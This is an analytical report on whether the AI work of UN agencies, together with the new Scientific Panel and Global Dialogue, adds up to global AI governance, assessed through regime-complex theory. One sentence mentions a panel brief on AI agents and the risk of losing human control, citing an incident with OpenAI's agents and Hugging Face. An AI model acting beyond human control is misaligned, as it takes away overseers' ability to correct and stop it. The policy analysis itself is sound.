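# Whether the AI work of UN agencies adds up to global AI governance

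## What UN agencies do on AI, and the question this raises

More than fifty separate organizations carry out the United Nations' work on artificial intelligence (AI). The International Labour Organization (ILO) has adopted a treaty that covers software used to manage workers. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes technical standards, UNESCO advises governments on ethics and education, and the World Food Programme uses AI and satellite images to guide disaster relief. No UN body is in charge of AI as a whole. Since 2023, member states have created a central scientific panel and an annual meeting on AI, but neither can make rules for the agencies or anyone else. Whether this work amounts to global governance of AI is disputed, and part of the dispute is about how the UN is structured.

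### How the UN is built

The UN is a loose group of organizations, and the Secretary-General does not head all of them. Its political centre in New York consists of the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote; the Security Council; and the Secretariat, which the Secretary-General runs. The specialized agencies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), the ILO and the ITU, are outside that centre. The Congressional Research Service (2021), the research arm of the US Congress, counts 15 of them and describes each as a legally independent organization with its own constitution. States founded each one by separate agreement. Some, including the ILO and the Universal Postal Union, are older than the UN, according to the United Nations' *UN Family of Organizations*.

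Each UN specialized agency has its own treaty and therefore its own membership. In April 2023 the United States belonged to all of them except UNESCO, the industrial development agency UNIDO and the tourism agency, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). American membership has changed more than once since then. The United States, which has the most prominent AI companies, was also outside UNESCO in 2021, so it had no vote when UNESCO's members adopted their recommendation on the ethics of AI.

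UN bodies are also funded separately. According to the United Nations' overview of its system, the specialized agencies receive both dues and voluntary contributions, while the funds and programmes, such as the UN Development Programme, depend on voluntary contributions. The funds and programmes are legally closer to the centre of the UN because they report to the General Assembly or the Economic and Social Council, but they too have their own governing bodies and budgets. "UN agencies" is the usual shorthand for all these bodies, and the legal difference only occasionally matters.

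The Secretary-General cannot order the ITU to drop a standard or the WHO to write one. He chairs the Chief Executives Board for Coordination, where the heads of the agencies sit, and in 2020 that board set up an Inter-Agency Working Group on AI led jointly by the ITU and UNESCO. The General Assembly has hardly more power over the agencies. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the new panel and dialogue, adopted as resolution 79/325, "requests" things of the Secretary-General but only "encourages" the agencies to take the new bodies' contributions into consideration. That encouragement covers only their work on building countries' AI capacity, within their own mandates and resources.

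### Five kinds of output

What the agencies produce falls roughly into binding rules, non-binding recommendations, voluntary technical standards, meetings, and help to governments.

Binding rules are rare, though two notable ones appeared in 2026. On 12 June the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work, according to Human Rights Watch in *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Under the text of the treaty, *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (ILO, 2026), a state that ratifies must make platforms tell workers, before they start, about any automated system that monitors them or generates decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of a significant decision that harms their access to work, and for a review if the platform withholds pay or suspends their account.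 The treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and it enters into force twelve months after the second ratification, so it cannot bind anyone before June 2027.

The other came from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a regional commission whose forum on vehicle standards includes countries far beyond Europe. In June it approved the first global regulations for fully driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system throughout the driving system's life, show that it drives at least as well as a competent human, fit a data recorder, and keep reporting on performance once the cars are on the road (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

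Recommendations are soft law, meaning they carry no legal obligation. The best known is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, adopted in November 2021. To help governments apply it, UNESCO offers one tool for assessing a country's readiness and another for assessing the ethical impact of a given AI system. The UN also based the ten principles for its own use of AI on the Recommendation.

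Voluntary rules can be a step toward binding ones. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has adopted a safety code for remotely controlled and autonomous cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*). The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). The code would therefore remain voluntary for more than five years, which is a long time in AI, though perhaps not in shipping.

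Technical standards are specifications that companies follow because they want their equipment to work together, or because a customer or a national law demands it. The ITU counts over 470 AI standards and related publications, some of them still in draft, in its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), a paper for its governing Council. A large part concerns telecommunications proper: running 5G networks, measuring speech quality, compressing images. Some reach further. One standard gives a method for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems, and ITU members are drafting others on security and identity for AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The ITU also works with other agencies, and by 2024 a joint group with the WHO had produced 35 specifications and reports on AI in healthcare, by the ITU's count. (Confusingly, the ITU's formal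 name for a standard is a "Recommendation".)

The largest of the meetings is the AI for Good Global Summit, which the ITU holds in Geneva. In 2025, the summit and a sister event together drew over 11,000 people from 169 countries. The programme around the summit covers much besides policy, including a start-up contest, a robotics competition for schoolchildren and a film festival, according to a 2026 briefing by AI for Good.

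UN agencies help governments through training and advice. In October 2025 the ITU launched an AI governance course in which officials draft five-year governance roadmaps for their own countries. Participants from 33 countries attended the first session. But much of the help agencies give is with using AI rather than governing it. The World Bank, for instance, has helped Croatia use AI to map the administrative procedures that businesses face.

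| Body | Field | Main AI output | Legal force | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNECE | Road vehicles | Regulations on automated driving (2026) | Binding in countries that apply them | Vehicle manufacturers |
| ILO | Work | Convention No. 193 (2026) | Binding on states that ratify, from 2027 at the earliest | Governments, and through them labour platforms |
| IMO | Shipping | Code for autonomous ships (2026) | None yet; mandatory version planned for 2032 | Governments, ship designers and operators |
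| UNESCO | Education, science, culture | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | None | Governments |
| ITU | Telecommunications | Over 470 standards and related publications | Voluntary | Mainly network operators and equipment makers |
| WHO | Health | Specifications and reports on health AI, with the ITU | Voluntary | Developers and health authorities |
| UN human rights office (OHCHR) | Human rights | Reports, such as one on privacy and AI (2021) | None | Governments and businesses |
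| UN crime and justice institute (UNICRI) | Policing and justice | Toolkit for responsible use of AI by police | None | Police forces |

### What the project counts measure

This activity is usually measured by the number of projects, which the ITU compiles from whatever the agencies send in. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2023* (2024) lists 408 projects from 47 entities, though the ITU later gave the figure as 406. The next edition, *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), covers 2024 and lists 729 projects from 53 entities. In December 2025 the agencies opened the UN AI Resource Hub, a searchable directory with over 750 entries (ITU, *UN working group launches new AI resource hub*). The 2026 AI for Good briefing gives more than 785 activities from 55 entities, and the ITU told its Council in March 2026 that the number was already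 above 800.

The total does not measure governance, although officials quote it as if it did. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the ITU cites the rise from 406 to 729 projects in a passage about the UN's growing role in AI governance. But its summary of the 2023 edition sorts the projects by development goal, subject, partner, output and status, without separating those that govern AI from those that use it. The most common outputs are reports and software tools, such as chatbots and dashboards. UN DESA, the UN's economic and social department, found the same in the 2024 edition.

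A different catalogue, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024), does split projects by type. A task force of the board gathered 716 projects, partly from the ITU's lists, with data up to August 2024. The report classes 363 of them (51%) as use cases and solutions, which are AI tools that the UN builds or runs for its own work. Examples include a transcription service at the intellectual property agency, a UNICEF pilot that looks for fraud in cash transfers, and a World Bank Group program that reads company disclosures.

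The other 353 are "activities and initiatives", and they divide as follows:

| Type of activity | Projects | Share of all 716 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, research, studies | 95 | 13% |
| Communities, platforms, gatherings | 88 | 12% |
| Training and courses | 48 | 7% |
| Strategies, standards, policies, principles | 43 | 6% |
| Technical services and assistance | 33 | 5% |
| Toolkits, frameworks, guidebooks | 27 | 4% |
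| Accelerators, competitions, venture funds | 19 | 3% |

Only the 43 strategies, standards, policies and principles look like governance at first sight, and even they include a UNECE effort to help energy utilities deploy machine learning. Adding every report and toolkit gives 165 projects, or 23%, which is surely too high because many of the reports study AI's effects on a field without proposing how to govern it. Training and technical help might add a few more. The ITU's own list of 729 projects overlaps with this catalogue and probably divides in a similar way, so a fair guess is that between one in sixteen and one in four of those projects also count as governance.

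The project count also gives equal weight to activities of very different sizes. The UN AI Resource Hub's *Browse Activities* page lists a single report by the UN's special rapporteur on privacy as one activity and a training scheme spanning several countries as another. The growth in the count is also partly an artefact of reporting. The ITU attributes some of the year-to-year movement to staff changes and to how much effort agencies put into reporting, and six entities contributed for the first time in the 2024 edition.

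### General-purpose and frontier AI

Most of the firmer rules apply to a particular use of AI, such as driving a car, steering a ship or managing a courier. General-purpose AI fits this pattern badly because people can put one model to many uses, and they choose most of them after the developer has built it. The large language model behind a chatbot, for example, can draft a letter, write software or answer a medical question. When the company trains it, nobody has settled which agency's field its uses will fall in.

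Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Today's frontier models will be ordinary before long, so a rule that named particular models would soon stop covering the frontier. Only a few companies build frontier models. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the Security Council in September 2026, according to a list of UN documents on AI maintained by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe.

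### The central steps since 2023

Alongside the agencies' work, member states and the Secretary-General have been building something at the centre. The main dates are these:

- October 2023: the Secretary-General forms a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from 33 countries, as IISD recounts in *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*. It publishes its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.
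- 22 September 2024: the General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact, in which member states decide to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance.
- 26 August 2025: the UN General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 without a vote and so gives both bodies their mandates.
- February 2026: the Assembly appoints the panel's members.
- 6–7 July 2026: governments and other participants meet in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

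The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one summary report a year, and in shorter thematic briefs where they see a need. Under the resolution, the annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe a danger and the evidence for it but may not tell governments what to do. In September 2026 the panel issued a brief on AI agents and the risk of losing human control, drawing on an incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

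The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss cooperation and share experience. Its topics include safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in countries' capacity, human rights, open-source models and the compatibility of national approaches. Two co-chairs write a summary of each meeting, but the Dialogue has no power to adopt rules. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, are to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which is the closest the process comes to a negotiated result. These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether and how the panel and the Dialogue continue. Until then, the Secretary-General has to support both with existing resources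 and voluntary contributions.

The mandates of the panel and the Dialogue cover only non-military AI. The UN General Assembly handles military AI in a separate series of resolutions, which began in December 2024 with *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security*. But an army can use a general-purpose model as readily as an office can, and the panel and the Dialogue can consider only the model's non-military uses.

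### Why the volume of activity does not settle the question

The question is whether the agencies' work and these new central bodies function together as a system of global AI governance or are separate efforts that leave general-purpose and frontier AI largely uncovered.

A count of eight hundred projects does not show whether the agencies' work adds up to global AI governance, because a translation tool adds as much to the total as a rule does. Even if the agencies had produced many rules, a serious problem could fall outside every agency's mandate, three sets of rules could conflict over the same problem, or the ministries and companies the rules were meant for might never read them. The lack of a central authority does not show that the agencies' work fails to fit together either, since institutions can divide a field among themselves without a superior. Scholars of international relations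 call a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them a regime complex, and they have debated for two decades when such an arrangement works.

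## How theory tells a working system from a patchwork

### From one regime to many

The theory of regime complexes starts from a smaller unit, the regime. A regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and decision procedures on which states' expectations converge in some area of international relations. This is the standard definition, which the American political scientist Stephen Krasner gave in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), and *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses it for AI. Principles are shared beliefs about how the world works and what is right, norms are general rights and duties, rules are specific instructions, and decision procedures are the ways members make choices together. A regime exists when governments plan on the assumption that others will mostly follow it, so an agency can publish a set of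 AI principles without creating a regime.

For a long time most scholars studied regimes singly, each with its own treaty and organization. Raustiala and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), broke with that habit. Their subject was the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and the genes in them, and they found five international regimes with a say in it:

- UPOV, a treaty of 1961, protects the rights of people who breed new plant varieties.
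- The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) hosted separate agreements on seeds.
- CGIAR, a network of crop research centres, ran gene banks that were open to everyone.
- The World Trade Organization (WTO) set minimum standards for patents and other intellectual property in an agreement known as TRIPS.
- The Convention on Biological Diversity, of 1992, dealt with access to wild species and with who shares in the profits.

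None of the five ranked above the others, and several of them could apply to the same seed. Raustiala and Victor called this arrangement a regime complex.

They expected rules to develop differently in a regime complex than in a single regime. Negotiators inherit older rules, so they cannot design new ones freely. Governments take a question to whichever forum suits them. Rules from different forums contradict each other, mostly where two regimes meet. Since nobody can renegotiate everything at once, governments write vague rules and work out the contradictions later, in practice.

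CGIAR's gene banks shared their seeds on the old principle that plant genes were the common heritage of mankind, while the Biodiversity Convention let states control access to the genes found on their territory. CGIAR's easiest options were to ignore the new rule, which infuriated developing countries, or to separate the samples it had collected before 1992 from later ones. Separating them was expensive and close to impossible, because breeders make a modern crop variety out of dozens of older strains. After about a decade, FAO members repaired the regime complex with a treaty that put 35 food crops and 29 feed crops into a common pool, with a share of any commercial profits going to conservation.

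Raustiala and Victor also noticed that broad negotiations with a public deadline, such as the trade talks, produced agreements even when governments disagreed, but those agreements tended to clash with rules elsewhere. The FAO's specialized seed talks moved fast when the main parties shared an interest and otherwise largely stalled. If the pattern holds for AI, specialized agencies will mostly produce rules that fit together, but often late.

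### What makes it a complex

Scholars still disagree about how to define a regime complex. Amandine Orsini, Jean-Frédéric Morin and Oran Young, in *Regime Complexes: A Buzz, a Boom, or a Boost for Global Governance?* (2013), require at least three regimes on a common subject, with overlapping members, whose interactions people recognize as potentially problematic. They drop the absence of hierarchy from the definition because they consider it ambiguous and unnecessary. Alter and Raustiala, in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (2018), restore it and treat it as the key political feature. Without a hierarchy, there is no agreed way to decide which of two conflicting international rules takes precedence, whereas within a country a court or parliament can usually settle the matter. The UN Charter does assert supremacy over other treaties, but states can and do contest such assertions.

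Whether the agencies' AI work forms a regime complex depends on the definition. If a complex requires interaction, their work forms one only where one agency's work affects another's. The IMO's code for autonomous ships and the ILO's treaty on platform work have almost nothing to do with each other, and labeling both "AI" does not connect them. Alter and Raustiala's definition is looser, requiring only that several bodies have a plausible claim to govern the same issue.

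Both definitions assume a shared issue, and some critics deny that AI is one. They see AI as a collection of technologies whose risks differ by industry. Cihon and colleagues call this objection important but not entirely convincing, because energy and the environment have equally unclear boundaries, yet governments run ministries for both. General-purpose models strengthen this reply because they are used across many industries.

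*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the theory describes commercial AI reasonably well, where standards bodies, laws and company ethics boards overlap. But it argues that the theory fails for strategic AI development, where the United States restricts chip exports, China seeks self-sufficiency, and their aims are incompatible. This argument is persuasive for export controls but less so for the models themselves, because a rule about how a company tests a general-purpose model would affect both its civilian and military uses.

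### How overlap can help

Governments seldom set out to build a regime complex. Alter and Raustiala explain that adding an institution is usually easier than changing an existing one. States created the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, for instance, because they wanted something more flexible than the WHO and closer to the private sector. Rising powers have another reason to add institutions, since older ones often reserve special roles for the countries that were strong when those institutions began. The resulting complex can still be useful in three main ways.

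One is a division of labour. Two bodies with overlapping mandates compete for members, money and attention. The competition may turn into a turf war, but it may also push each body towards the part of the job it does best, until the split is settled. This requires their members to want the same split, which is far from certain when a country is represented by different ministries in each body.

Several bodies can also try different rules when nobody knows what a good one looks like, and governments that could never agree on a comprehensive treaty may still agree on parts of it. Trying different rules teaches very little, though, unless somebody collects and compares the results.

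Overlap can also protect against failure. If a single global institution stalls or an industry captures it, everything under it suffers. Cihon and colleagues point out that a regime complex would fail as badly only if all its institutions broke down or stopped innovating at the same time. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* similarly argues for a distributed network of AI bodies because of its redundancy and resilience.

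These benefits conflict, however. Insurance requires two bodies that can do the same job, and a clean division of labour leaves only one. If only the ILO deals with platform work and few states ratify its treaty, no second organization is ready to take over. So an observer who praises the agencies for both neat specialization and resilience is counting at least part of the benefit twice.

### How overlap can harm

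The most obvious harm of a patchwork is contradictory rules. Besides causing confusion, they let a government meet whichever obligation is convenient and claim that doing so prevents it from meeting the other. Leaders can also take credit for joining an institution, then blame it when the problem persists, while the institutions blame one another. Some goals fall outside every institution's mandate.

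Taking part also costs money. A large state can send separate delegations to every meeting and hire specialists to track how the rules interact, while a small ministry may have two or three officials for all of this work. Each extra forum means more travel, monitoring and reporting, for civil society groups as well as governments. The institutions also have to pay for their own AI experts, who are scarce.

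Scholars have long disagreed about whether complexity favours powerful states. Alter and Raustiala report the political scientist Daniel Drezner's view that when many institutions cover the same field, common rules do less to offset differences in power, so outcomes more closely reflect those differences. A powerful state can leave a forum, or threaten to, when it dislikes a decision. Other scholars reply that complexity gives more influence to experts, campaigners and international civil servants, who learn to work around obstructive governments. The long dispute over intellectual property provides some evidence for both views.

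### Intellectual property: one dispute, many forums

Forum shopping means choosing, leaving or creating institutions to get the outcome one prefers. For example, UNCTAD, the UN's conference on trade and development, tried to take up intellectual property rights in trade. Developed states resisted and, as Cihon and colleagues recount, tried to push the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright, and then to the trade talks that created the WTO. Developing states protested against the move but failed to stop it.

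Raustiala and Victor explain that the trade talks suited the United States well because membership was hard to get and members had to accept the agreements as a package. American negotiators could therefore offer developing countries the access to rich countries' markets that they badly wanted, in exchange for the patent protection that mattered to American firms. In a forum that dealt only with patents, there would have been little to trade. The result was the 1994 TRIPS agreement, which set minimum standards of protection for all WTO members.

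Developing countries shopped for forums too. In 1983 they used the FAO, where they held the majority, to declare all plant genetic resources a common heritage. Many of them later came to prefer national control over their plants. They turned to the biodiversity negotiations, which were easy to enter, and added their own demands on intellectual property. Some of the language in the resulting Biodiversity Convention can be read as placing patents below environmental protection and development. Raustiala and Victor call this strategic inconsistency, in which states deliberately write a rule that conflicts with one in another forum to make that forum reopen the question.

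The two agreements had broadly the same member states, but environment ministries dominated one negotiation and trade ministries the other, so the same governments signed rules with conflicting aims. The same could happen with AI, because the ministry that represents a country at the ITU is rarely the one that represents it at the ILO or UNESCO. Even with universal membership in all three agencies, a single government may take different positions in each.

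The richer side mostly won. Private and state ownership replaced the common heritage almost everywhere, and Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has led most successful moves from one forum to another. But negotiators could not agree on a single system for protecting plant varieties, so TRIPS let countries use patents or some other effective system, and the review promised after four years dragged on. The shared pool of staple crops also survived. This supports Drezner's view somewhat better than its rival, because weaker states could make the new rules vaguer and win exceptions but could not stop them. Market access decided the outcome. A forum can extract commitments when it controls something countries need, but most of what UN agencies produce on AI is advice.

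### Standards for judging a complex

Overlap has no single effect, so judging a particular regime complex requires criteria. Early in this century, scholars of the environment praised regime complexes as flexible and adaptable, and *Regime Complexes as a Model of Multilateral Governance* (2023) examines whether they have proved to be so. *The complex effects of regime complexity* (2025) argues that the effects depend on why actors turn an overlap into an open conflict over whose norms prevail.

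*The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (Biermann et al., 2009) classifies fragmentation by how closely institutions are linked, whether their core norms conflict, and whether the most important countries support the same bodies. Fragmentation is synergistic when nearly all countries belong to a core institution and the other institutions are closely tied to it and have compatible norms. It is cooperative when the ties are looser and some important countries stay outside the core, but the parties still work together without open conflict. It is conflictive when the institutions have little connection, their norms contradict each other, and major countries back rival bodies. TRIPS and the Biodiversity Convention come close to this last type. The scheme is harder to apply to AI because it is unclear which institution would be the core, since the Global Dialogue cannot make rules.

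Robert Keohane and David Victor proposed six criteria in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They wrote for climate policy, but nothing in the list is peculiar to it:

- Coherence: the parts are compatible and reinforce one another.
- Accountability: the institutions answer to the relevant audiences, including the public and civil society as well as governments.
- Determinacy: the rules are clear enough for states to know what they must do and what to expect of others.
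- Sustainability: the arrangement can last and withstand shocks, so that people can plan around it.
- Epistemic quality: the rules match the available scientific knowledge and change when the knowledge does.
- Fairness: the benefits spread widely, and the rules do not discriminate against states willing to cooperate.

Determinacy, or how precise the rules are, is important here and easy to overlook. A complex can look coherent only because its members have said nothing precise, since vague documents never contradict each other. Governments know this, and they often choose broad wording to hide a disagreement.

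Cihon and colleagues designed their scheme for AI. They advised watching the existing bodies for three things before deciding on a central one, since a badly designed centre might be worse than fragmentation. "Conflict" is how far the bodies' principles and outputs oppose one another over time. "Coordination" is the steps they take to complement each other, such as liaison arrangements and joint projects. "Catalyst" is whether the bodies organize themselves to fill gaps before those gaps cause trouble. The gaps they listed in 2020 included AI-enabled cyberwarfare and machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

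They also suggested how to measure all this. Researchers could survey experts and officials, analyse which bodies cite which, and use language-processing software to search documents for contradictions. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory or the UN's Chief Executives Board could review the findings regularly. The plan is practical, but every measure concerns the institutions and their texts, and none would show whether a company or ministry had done anything differently. Agencies with consistent, up-to-date guidance could score well on all three measures even if nobody used it.

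### Four tests

The criteria overlap a good deal, so this report condenses them into four tests for UN agencies' work on AI. The tests are a working tool, and none of the scholars above proposed them in this form.

| Test | Question | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does some body's mandate reach the problem? | Biermann and colleagues on whether major countries take part; the gaps listed by Cihon and colleagues |
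| Coherence | Do the outputs fit together? | Keohane and Victor's coherence and determinacy; Biermann and colleagues on conflicting norms; "conflict" and "coordination" in Cihon and colleagues |
| Effect | Does anyone's conduct change? | Krasner's emphasis on expectations; Keohane and Victor's determinacy and accountability, which make a change likelier |
| Gap-filling | Do the bodies take up new problems? | "Catalyst" in Cihon and colleagues; Keohane and Victor's epistemic quality and sustainability |

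Coverage depends on whose conduct is at issue and at what stage. A mandate over health care covers a doctor's use of a chatbot, but it does not obviously cover the company's decisions while training the underlying model, where some of the risk may arise. Coverage also depends on which countries are members, because a body can have a suitable mandate but no authority over the states where the main developers are based.

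Coherence requires agencies to avoid duplicating each other's work as well as contradicting each other. If three agencies write nearly the same checklist for the same health ministry, their advice is consistent, but two of them have wasted their effort and the ministry has lost some of its time. Vague texts rarely conflict, so a finding of coherence is most informative where the rules are specific.

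Effect is the hardest test to pass and to apply. It requires a comparison with what would have happened anyway. A government that adopts an AI law two years after an agency's recommendation may have followed the recommendation, copied a neighbour, or responded to a scandal at home.

Gap-filling, unlike coverage, measures how an arrangement changes over time. An arrangement may cover every problem known today but have no way to detect new ones, or it may start with large gaps and close them quickly. Speed is a large part of this test for frontier AI, because a repair that took ten years, as it did for the gene banks, would span many generations of models.

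Fairness has no test of its own, which is a real weakness. In principle, the agencies could pass all four tests even if only rich states could afford to take part in their meetings. The coverage test detects only part of this problem, such as when a poor country belongs to a body on paper but has nobody to send.

The tests may also have different results in different fields. If the rules for driverless cars and for autonomous ships both worked well, there would be two working regimes. They would form part of a system for governing AI only if there were also a venue for dealing with problems that cross fields, especially those raised by general-purpose models.

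### What a map of AI institutions can show

Researchers have started to map the existing AI regime complex. In March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* predicted that the world would get several institutions across several fields rather than a single solution. Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg then produced the first systematic analysis, *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence*, forthcoming in Global Studies Quarterly. They coded more than a hundred institutions and found that these had no hierarchy, were concentrated in Europe and were only weakly divided by function, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026).

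*The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, a related conference paper by Geith, uses data from 2015 to 2024 and describes a regime complex along four dimensions. Roughly, scale is how many institutions there are, diversity is how much they differ in kind, density is how far they overlap or connect, and hierarchy is whether any of them ranks above the rest.

Because these institutions have no hierarchy, anyone who wants them to fit together has to persuade them. Scholars call this orchestration, and it relies on information, training and incentives. The concentration in Europe is more awkward, since the companies that build frontier models are mostly American and Chinese. But the weak division by function bears most directly on whether the institutions form a system or a patchwork. It suggests that AI institutions in general had not yet settled on a division of labour. It is weaker evidence about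 UN agencies, whose founding treaties already assign them separate fields. The map would also look the same whether institutions doing similar jobs were wasting effort or providing insurance.

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) separates mapping and explaining AI governance from judging it. The coding by Guey and colleagues illustrates why. They coded fifteen AI instruments and institutions by who may join, what they emphasize, and how much formal machinery they have. They calculated emphasis by adding the weights each gives to sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting the weights it gives to rights and safety. On this measure, the European Union's AI Act scored −2.0, UNESCO's Recommendation +1.0, and the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, coded together, zero.

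WAICO, the organization that China proposed in 2025, scored +2.0 and was designed to admit any sovereign state. No established multilateral body combined those features, and the only other entry in that corner of the chart was an earlier Chinese declaration. In June 2026, however, WAICO consisted of a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, and it scored one out of five for formal machinery. Guey and colleagues say they placed it by its design because it had no record to assess.

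Maps are therefore good evidence of mandates and membership, which make up much of the coverage test. They help with coherence by showing where two bodies might conflict, but they show almost nothing about effect. Alter and Raustiala made the same complaint about research on regime complexes generally, that scholars had mapped many of them but had done much less to show how complexity shapes outcomes.

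Hofmann, Cai and colleagues (2025) add in *Introducing Organizational (Dis)Entanglements* that the structure does not reveal what organizations and their members do over time, and that this research has paid little attention to power. In their example, Russia's quarrel with the United States after it invaded Ukraine brought the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe almost to a standstill, while in the UN Security Council the same two countries continued to make decisions about peacekeeping operations. A chart of memberships would show both countries in both bodies, but not how differently those bodies were functioning.

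## The case that the agencies form a working system

The fullest argument that the UN already has much of what AI governance needs is the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024). In October 2023, when politicians and AI executives were calling for a new international AI body, two of the Board's committees asked the Inter-Agency Working Group to examine what already existed, which led to the paper. Several scholars outside the UN hold related views, though they usually give the agencies a smaller role.

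### The UN's inventory of its own rules

The working group surveyed 57 UN entities, of which 44 replied, and interviewed ten of them. Respondents named over 50 laws and other instruments, which the group sorted by how closely they concern AI. Some deal with AI directly, such as UNESCO's Recommendation or the WHO's guidance on AI in health. Others deal with a neighbouring subject, such as data protection. The rest are general treaties broad enough to cover AI. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, protects privacy and fair trials whether or not AI is involved.

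The binding entries in the inventory are treaties on other subjects, while the instruments written specifically for AI are guidance, standards and toolkits. So the claim that binding international law already covers AI is correct, but it depends on someone working out what these older treaties require of AI systems.

The working group also named four functions that global AI governance has to perform: building agreement on the science, setting norms and standards, coordinating and enforcing regulation, and helping poorer countries to benefit. It found institutions to learn from for each function, most of them in the UN system. For instance, the UN's climate panel assesses science, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets rules for air travel and audits how well states apply them. The group therefore concluded that the existing instruments are "a strong foundation" and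 that UN entities have "already tested" the necessary functions. But UN entities have mostly tested them in fields other than AI, and the group acknowledged "some gaps" in all four functions for AI.

The inventory's annex has about seventy entries, but they include a publication on lean manufacturing and a practical guide to a standard for innovation management, and the ILO's 1958 convention on discrimination is listed twice. The number of instruments, like the number of projects, is therefore a poor measure of how much AI governance exists. The stronger part of the case is the expertise of particular agencies.

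### The argument from expertise

When a diagnostic program misses a tumour, the hospital, the manufacturer and the national regulator of medical devices have to act. The WHO already works with all of them. It has published guidance on the evidence that developers of AI medical devices should produce, including how to monitor a device once it is on sale. The WHO has to hire people who understand machine learning, but supporters of the existing agencies are probably right that a new AI agency would find it much harder to learn medicine and earn the trust of health ministries.

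The same reasoning applies to aircraft and workplaces. ICAO's Council adopts aviation standards by a two-thirds vote, and the organization has begun to consider how its founding treaty applies to AI. At the ILO, trade unions and employers write the rules with governments, so a standard on automated management has to be acceptable to people who know what it is like to work under such a system and to people who would have to pay for it.

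Narrow subjects may also be easier to negotiate. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination points to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the WHO's tobacco convention, where governments could argue about particular refrigerants or the sale of cigarettes to minors. Negotiating over specific uses of AI separately might produce "small but material wins" sooner than a general treaty would.

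Klein and Patrick reach a similar conclusion in their 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, comparing AI to electricity, which affects every part of society. They argue that no single body could write standards for all of AI's uses, so they want existing institutions to become "as AI literate as possible, as soon as possible". They observe that the United States took this approach in October 2023, when President Biden ordered federal departments to draw up guidelines for their own sectors. They add that agency staff should not do this work alone, since standards have no practical effect unless governments back them.

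Events since 2024 have strengthened this argument. When the White Paper appeared, the ILO was only planning global standards for platform work, and the UNECE was still working with the ITU on automated driving. By mid-2026, the ILO had adopted its convention and the UNECE had adopted its regulations for driverless vehicles. The ILO had dealt with employers for decades, and the UNECE with carmakers, so these rules are the best evidence that sector knowledge can lead to firm rules on AI.

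The argument is weaker when a problem does not begin in any one sector. If a hospital and an airline use the same general-purpose model, a defect can cause trouble in both, and each agency will see only its own part. The working group recognized this difficulty and thought that certifying general-purpose systems would require agencies to collaborate. It left open whether the UN had any role in existential risks from AI or in complex AI-driven attacks on states.

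### Versions from outside the UN

Klein and Patrick expect a regime complex organized by function, with different institutions for scientific understanding, standards, sharing the benefits, and collective security. They see some useful work for the UN. The ITU, for example, could collect governments' reports on their own AI rules, much as members of the World Trade Organization must declare their subsidies. But they expect the UN to have a limited part in setting standards, because democracies are unlikely to agree with China and Russia on more than a minimum. The G7, a group of rich democracies, could set higher standards for itself. They found no existing institution that could be adapted for scientific assessment, and thought governments would probably have to create one.

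*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) gives a less hopeful view of the present. It describes the existing regime complex as weak, with a few links between institutions that otherwise mostly work apart. The paper accepts this separation where efforts have little need of each other, as with talks on autonomous weapons and technical standards for business software. It considers separate efforts harmful where everyone would gain from a common answer, as with basic principles for AI.

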